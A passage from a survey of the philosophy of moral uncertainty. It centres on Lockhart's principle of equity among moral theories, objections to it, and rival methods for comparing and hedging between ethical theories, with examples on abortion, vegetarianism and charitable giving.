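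People can be wrong to dismiss a moral conclusion as absurd. John Newton, who wrote "Amazing Grace", was a slave trader before he became an abolitionist, and his later view would have seemed absurd to him when he was younger. According to Moller, he learned no new facts that explain the change. He had seen what happened on the ships and only later understood what it meant morally. Moller also found that philosophers were openly hostile to his argument when he used abortion as the main example, but received it quite differently when he used vegetarianism. This suggests that some of them judged the argument by whether they liked its conclusion.

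Weatherson's worry is more serious for Lockhart's original rule, under which any difference in confidence is decisive, however trivial the possible wrong. Moller thinks it implausible that we must ruin our lives to avoid a remote chance of doing something slightly wrong. Someone can agree with him and still think that a moderate chance of a grave wrong is a good reason not to eat steak.

### Moral risks on the other side

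MacAskill and colleagues think the usual arguments from moral uncertainty are too simple, though they do not reject this kind of argument. The usual arguments assume that one option is morally safe and address one issue at a time. But an uncertain person has doubts about many moral questions at once, and these doubts can favor different options.

Buying beef affects cattle indirectly, by adding to demand, so that farmers raise and kill more of them. Some of those animals may have fairly happy lives. On total utilitarianism, which aims at the greatest sum of wellbeing, it may therefore be wrong *not* to buy beef, and someone who finds total utilitarianism very plausible might have to buy it.

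Factory-farmed chicken is an easier case because the birds' lives seem bad, and MacAskill and colleagues think the simple argument is basically right here. But the argument still assumes that such lives are not worth living, which is partly a moral question. A strict diet can also cost money that might have gone to charity. They use an estimate that about $3,200 can do as much good as saving a life in a poor country, and calculate that an extra $1.53 a week would add up to that amount over forty years.

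They treat abortion the same way. On some views, it is wrong to have a child who will not be happy enough, or to add to an overpopulated world. Anti-natalists think it is almost always wrong to have children. Continuing a pregnancy and giving the child up for adoption also takes time and money that could help others. Other views count against abortion, including some on which it is good to create a happy person.

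Moller had anticipated part of this. He allows that it might be wrong to continue a pregnancy in unusual cases, such as when another child would cause others in the community to starve. But he says that having the child would have to be about as wrong as killing an innocent person to balance the risk of doing something that bad. Worries about overpopulation probably don't reach that level for most people, though anti-natalism might. The point about time and money also seems to apply only to a woman who would use them to help others. So Lockhart's second premise may hold for many women, but he cannot defend it without discussing which moral views deserve credence and how much. That discussion is a large part of the work he hoped applied ethicists could skip, and MacAskill and colleagues expect moral uncertainty to give applied ethicists more work.

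Even settled credences may not determine what someone should do. MacAskill and colleagues imagine Harry, who is unsure whether animals' welfare matters as much as people's or only one ten-thousandth as much. If it matters as much, the reason could be that animals matter far more than he thought, or that people matter far less. In their simplified example, eating chicken scores 99 and a vegetarian meal scores 10 if animals' welfare matters one ten-thousandth as much. If animals matter far more than he thought, chicken scores −9,900 and the vegetarian meal still scores 10, so Harry should avoid chicken if his credence in equality is above about 0.9 per cent. If people matter far less, chicken scores −0.99 and the vegetarian meal 0.001, so he should avoid chicken only if his credence is above about 98.9 per cent.

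## Comparing moral theories: Lockhart's equity principle and what followed

Calculating expected moral rightness means adding up scores from different moral theories, so Lockhart needs to answer Hudson's objection that the theories have no common scale. The lottery winner example used scores of 1, 0.9 and 0 without showing that such a scale exists.

Tarsney describes a case in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison* where it is hard to see what the scale for comparing theories could be. Someone must decide whether to kill one person to save five. She divides her credence evenly between classical utilitarianism, on which she should, and an absolutist theory on which killing the innocent is always wrong. Suppose the right way to hedge is to kill only if it would save at least seven people. It is unclear what would make seven the correct threshold rather than six or twelve.

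### The equity principle

Tarsney credits Lockhart with the first proposed solution, the Principle of Equity among Moral Theories (PEMT). Under this principle, the competing theories' best options in each choice count as equally right, and their worst options as equally wrong. But if a theory ranks all the available options equally, they all count as maximally right under that theory.

Let vᵢ(A) be the value of option A under theory i, and let maxᵢ and minᵢ be the values of the best and worst available options under that theory. Then A's degree of moral rightness is:

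rᵢ(A) = (vᵢ(A) − minᵢ) / (maxᵢ − minᵢ)

The best option scores 1 and the worst scores 0. Multiplying a theory's values by ten doesn't change the scores, because the tens cancel. If a theory rates all the options equally, the formula would divide by zero, so the exception gives each option a score of 1. This adds the same amount to every option, so it doesn't affect the ranking.

Lockhart recognises that PEMT might look like something he "concocted" to make moral hedging possible. He defends it as a principle of fair competition between theories. In a democratic election, every qualified voter's vote counts equally, even if some voters care much more about the result than others. Similarly, he says, PEMT favours no theory over another. MacAskill and colleagues compare PEMT to range voting, in which each voter scores every candidate from, say, 0 to 10 and the highest total wins.

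When there are only two options, PEMT assigns 1 to the option a theory ranks higher and 0 to the other, so the option with more total credence behind it wins, however much is at stake. If the lottery winner can give only to her family or to charity, charity's score under the family view drops from 0.9 to 0, and family wins by 0.6 to 0.4. Bob, whose case Harman used against Uncertaintism, should now teach his daughter to drive, by 0.9 to 0.1. That result is welcome, but PEMT reaches it by ignoring how wrong each option might be, and Lockhart had moved to expected rightness in order to take that into account.

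A third option can change the result, even if nobody would choose it. Suppose a person has a credence of 0.6 in Theory 1 and 0.4 in Theory 2:

| Option | Value under Theory 1 | Value under Theory 2 | Expected rightness with only x and y | Expected rightness with x, y and z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 10 | 0 | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.60 | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.60 |
| y | 8 | 10 | 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.40 | 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.88 |
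| z | 0 | 0 | not available | 0 |

Without z, y is the worst option under Theory 1 and scores 0. With z available, y is nearly as good as x under that theory and scores 0.8. Adding z therefore changes the winning option from x to y.

### Sepielli's objections

In his 2006 review of the book, Sepielli objected that PEMT treats theories equally even when different amounts of rightness are at stake. Suppose someone is considering a small lie that would be a grave wrong under a strict Kantian theory but only slightly wrong under utilitarianism, because it would briefly irritate a friend. PEMT still rates the rightness of the options on the full scale from 0 to 1 under both theories.

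Another question in the review is how Lockhart could represent theories with lexical priorities, where one consideration outweighs any amount of another, and theories that recognise supererogation, or good acts beyond what duty requires. In *Moral Uncertainty and Permissibility*, Barry and Tomlin (2016) note that Lockhart argues against the concept of supererogation, but they reply that a theory of moral uncertainty should also work for people who have some credence in supererogation.

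Sepielli (2013), in *Moral uncertainty and the principle of equity among moral theories*, added four objections. One is that PEMT makes the ranking of x and y depend on whether z is available, although the ranking of two options should not depend on what else is available. Another is that PEMT assigns inconsistent values. The gap between x and y is equally large under both theories without z, but with z it is 0.2 under Theory 1 and 1 under Theory 2. These comparisons cannot both be right if PEMT describes how the theories really compare.

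Sepielli also objects that PEMT can lead to a dominated course of action, meaning one that is worse than some available alternative according to every theory in which the person has credence. To see how, suppose the same person chooses between x and y, and later chooses among three further options:

| Later option | Value under Theory 1 | Value under Theory 2 | Expected rightness |
|---|---|---|---|
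| p | 17 | 5 | 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.91 |
| q | 20 | 0 | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.60 |
| r | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Following PEMT, she chooses x and then p. If the values of the two choices can be added together, her total is 27 under Theory 1 and 5 under Theory 2. Choosing y and then q would have given her 28 and 10, which is better under both theories.

Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, shows that the same thing can happen when a person's credences change. Suppose she has a credence of 0.5 in each of two theories, Theory 1 and Theory 2, and is about to read a paper that will raise her credence in one of them to 0.6. She will then choose between a safe option, worth 4 under both theories, and a risky one, worth 5 under the theory that the paper supports and 1 under the other. With only two options, PEMT favours the risky one by 0.6 to 0.4, whichever theory the paper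 supports. But if Theory 1 is true, the chance that the paper supports it is 0.6, so planning to take the risky option has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 under Theory 1. By symmetry, it is also 3.4 under Theory 2, whereas planning to take the safe option is worth 4 under both.

Sepielli's remaining objection is that PEMT is arbitrary. Even if theories deserve equal treatment, it is not clear why one should equalise their best and worst values rather than, say, their best and average values.

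### What a defender can say

The best defence of PEMT is to present it as a way to decide when there is no fact about how moral theories compare. MacAskill and colleagues read it this way and use the same defence for their own rule. If nothing makes the stakes higher under Kantianism than under utilitarianism, PEMT cannot get the difference wrong. On this reading, it is also not inconsistent, because it makes no claim about how the theories compare.

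Utilitarianism by itself implies that a decision about a million deaths matters more than a decision about a pinprick, but PEMT gives utilitarianism the same influence over both. In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) find it natural that someone facing several choices should give priority in each choice to the theories under which that choice matters more than the other choices. Because PEMT cannot do this, the person in the example gives up 10 units under Theory 2 to gain 2 under Theory 1, and later gives up 3 under Theory 1 to gain only 5 under Theory 2.

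Lockhart's third amendment, which tells people to judge whole courses of action, avoids this problem. If she applies PEMT once to every combination of the two choices, the best plan is y followed by p, which is worth 25 under Theory 1 and 15 under Theory 2. No other plan is better under both. But her later choice then depends partly on options she no longer has. Gustafsson finds this implausible and sees no reason to give special authority to the moment when she made the plan.

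The effect of z is harder to explain away. MacAskill and colleagues, whose rule has the same feature, say they are unsure how serious it is. In elections, this kind of dependence encourages tactical voting, but that problem doesn't arise with moral theories, whose rankings are fixed. It is still odd that the choice between the other two options should depend on z, which nobody wants.

Sepielli considered but did not endorse a version of PEMT that equalises the best and worst *conceivable* options. This would make z irrelevant, since the scale would no longer depend on which options are available. But many theories have no best conceivable option. Under total utilitarianism, for example, adding another happy person always improves the world, so there is no range to equalise.

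### Equal variance instead of equal range

MacAskill and colleagues agree that Lockhart gave no good reason for choosing the range. They think his idea of fairness can supply one if it means that a theory's influence on decisions should depend only on the person's credence in it. On this basis, they propose equalising the variance of each theory's values, which is the average squared distance from their mean. In practice, one subtracts the mean from each value and divides by the standard deviation, the square root of the variance:

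sᵢ(A) = (vᵢ(A) − meanᵢ) / SDᵢ

The first of their two arguments starts from a theory that gives every option the same value and so has no influence on the decision. With two options, one can plot any theory as a point on a graph, with its value for one option on the horizontal axis and its value for the other on the vertical. The theories with no influence lie on a diagonal line. The further a theory is from that line, the more influence it has, and this distance is proportional to the standard deviation of the theory's values. The same reasoning works for any finite number of options. Their second argument, which they find more compelling, borrows the idea of voting power. They measure a theory's influence by how much a tiny increase in the person's credence in it would be expected to improve her decision by that theory's own standards. Equalising this influence also means equalising variance.

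They illustrate the problem with equal ranges through the case of Sophie, who could lie to a murderer at her door to save her family. She has 99 per cent credence in a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from saving 10 billion lives down to forcing 10 billion people to live in agony. Her other 1 per cent is in an absolutist theory that forbids lying. If PEMT equalises ranges across all possible situations, lying under the absolutist theory is as bad as that agony under utilitarianism, so Sophie must not lie, even if her credence in absolutism is only 0.000001 per cent.

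This is a strong objection to equalising ranges across all situations, but Lockhart equalises them within each choice. If Sophie can only lie or tell the truth, his version favours lying by 0.99 to 0.01.

Equal variance does not solve the problem with z either, at least when applied within a single choice, as MacAskill and colleagues tentatively recommend. With two options, the standard deviation is always half the range, so the two methods agree and x beats y. Once z is available, y wins by about 0.84 to 0.27. Gustafsson's example about the paper is an equally strong objection to both methods.

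PEMT has one advantage over equalizing variance, because splitting an option into two equivalent versions, such as flipping a switch to the left or to the right, can change a theory's variance but not its range. MacAskill and colleagues deal with this by giving each option a size and dividing that size among its versions. Gustafsson replies that adding a genuine duplicate of an option can still change the result.

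### Comparisons without rescaling

Other philosophers have tried to compare theories without relying on the range or spread of their values. In "Rejecting Ethical Deflationism" (2006), Jacob Ross suggested working backwards from judgements about what an uncertain person should do. Suppose we are confident that someone should give up steak once her credence that eating it is wrong reaches 0.2, but not before. At that point 0.2 times the possible wrong equals 0.8 times the possible loss, so the wrong of eating steak must be four times as great as the loss from giving it up. Tarsney objects that this doesn't explain *why* the ratio is four, which is what sceptics doubt anyone can explain.

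Ross also held that, when we choose a theory to act on, we should consider how probable it is and how much its values for our options differ. Barry and Tomlin argue against acting on any single theory. In their example, Sue can kill one person to save ten, mildly harm one person to save eight, or do nothing. On a consequentialist theory, these options score 0, −2 and −20. On a theory that gives great weight to not harming people, they score −20, −2 and 0. If Sue finds the theories about equally plausible, she should cause the mild harm, even though it is wrong on both theories.

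In 2009 Sepielli proposed finding options for which two theories give the same *ratios* between value gaps, and treating the corresponding gaps as equal across the theories. An example from MacAskill and colleagues shows that the resulting exchange rate can depend on which options are chosen. Annie and Betty are both 16, and a drug would give each of them nine more years. Saving both is twice as good as saving one under both utilitarianism and prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to benefits for the worse off. If prioritarian value is the square root of years lived, saving Betty as well as Annie adds √25 − √16 = 1 unit, compared with 9 under utilitarianism, so one prioritarian unit is worth 9 utilitarian units. But if both women are 64, saving Betty adds only about 0.54 prioritarian units, and one unit is worth about 17. Sepielli later abandoned the proposal because of inconsistencies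 of this kind.

Tarsney's own approach compares theories through what they have in common. Clara is certain that consequentialism is true and that pleasure has value, but she is unsure whether beauty does too. Let p be her credence that only pleasure matters. If H is the amount of pleasure an option produces, and B is the amount of beauty, measured in units each worth one unit of pleasure if beauty matters, then:

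EV(option) = H + (1 − p)B

With p at 0.7, an option with 6 units of pleasure and 20 of beauty has an expected value of 12 and beats one with 10 units of pleasure alone. This works because pleasure has the same value on both of her theories, which Tarsney admits is not always true. The method may never settle the choice between utilitarianism and absolutism. But Tarsney argues that a few clear comparisons are enough to refute the claim that hedging is never possible, and this seems right.

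Barry and Tomlin think Lockhart's approach neglects theories on which it matters that people have a range of permissible options. For example, someone may think it fine to give away a windfall and still object to being *required* to give it away. So Barry and Tomlin score whole sets of permissible options rather than individual options.

In Barry and Tomlin's example, a person has a credence of 0.4 in a consequentialist theory on which option A is right, B is slightly wrong (−1) and C is gravely wrong (−20). She has a credence of 0.6 in a second theory, on which all three are permissible and having a choice matters. Permitting only A scores 0 on the first theory and −10 on the second, because it is so restrictive. Weighted by her credences, the total is −6. Permitting A and B scores −0.5 on the first theory (the average of 0 and −1) and −2 on the second, for a weighted total of −1.4. Permitting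 all three scores −7 and 0, for a weighted total of −2.8. Permitting A and B has the highest total, so she may do either. The method still needs scores on a common scale, and Barry and Tomlin accept that it makes intertheoretic comparison harder, because she must compare restrictions as well as wrongs.

### Recent work and the book's standing

Kaczmarek and colleagues try to do without intertheoretic comparisons. They imagine that each theory has a representative who bargains with the others. In one case, Jane divides her credence equally between total utilitarianism, which favours a fertility charity, and anti-natalism, which favours a contraception charity. If she splits her savings between these charities, their effects cancel out. Both theories rank paying for malaria nets above achieving nothing, so the representatives have reason to agree on the nets. Like PEMT, this approach treats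 theories somewhat like people with competing interests, but their representatives bargain instead of voting.

*Accounting for Context* (2026), a paper on aligning AI systems with human values, studies general methods for combining moral theories, paired with functions that adjust for context. It shows that some of these pairings violate the weak Pareto principle, which requires the overall ranking to place one option below another whenever every theory does. The proof concerns methods that can rank option a above option b, given suitable credences, whenever a's score on one theory is higher than b's score on another. The proof therefore compares scores across theories directly, whereas Lockhart would first equalise the theories' ranges.

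Lockhart's book can fairly be called the first modern book on the general problem of moral uncertainty, though it was not the first work on the subject. Catholic theologians had debated a closely related question for centuries, and Hudson, Oddie and Gracely all wrote about moral uncertainty before 2000. Lockhart had also defended a principle close to "do what is most likely to be right" in a 1992 article. But in 2020 MacAskill and colleagues could find "only one book and fewer than twenty published articles" that dealt with the topic at length in modern times. Barry and Tomlin call Lockhart's book "pioneering", and philosophers still use its term "My Favourite Theory" for the rival view that one should simply follow the most probable theory.
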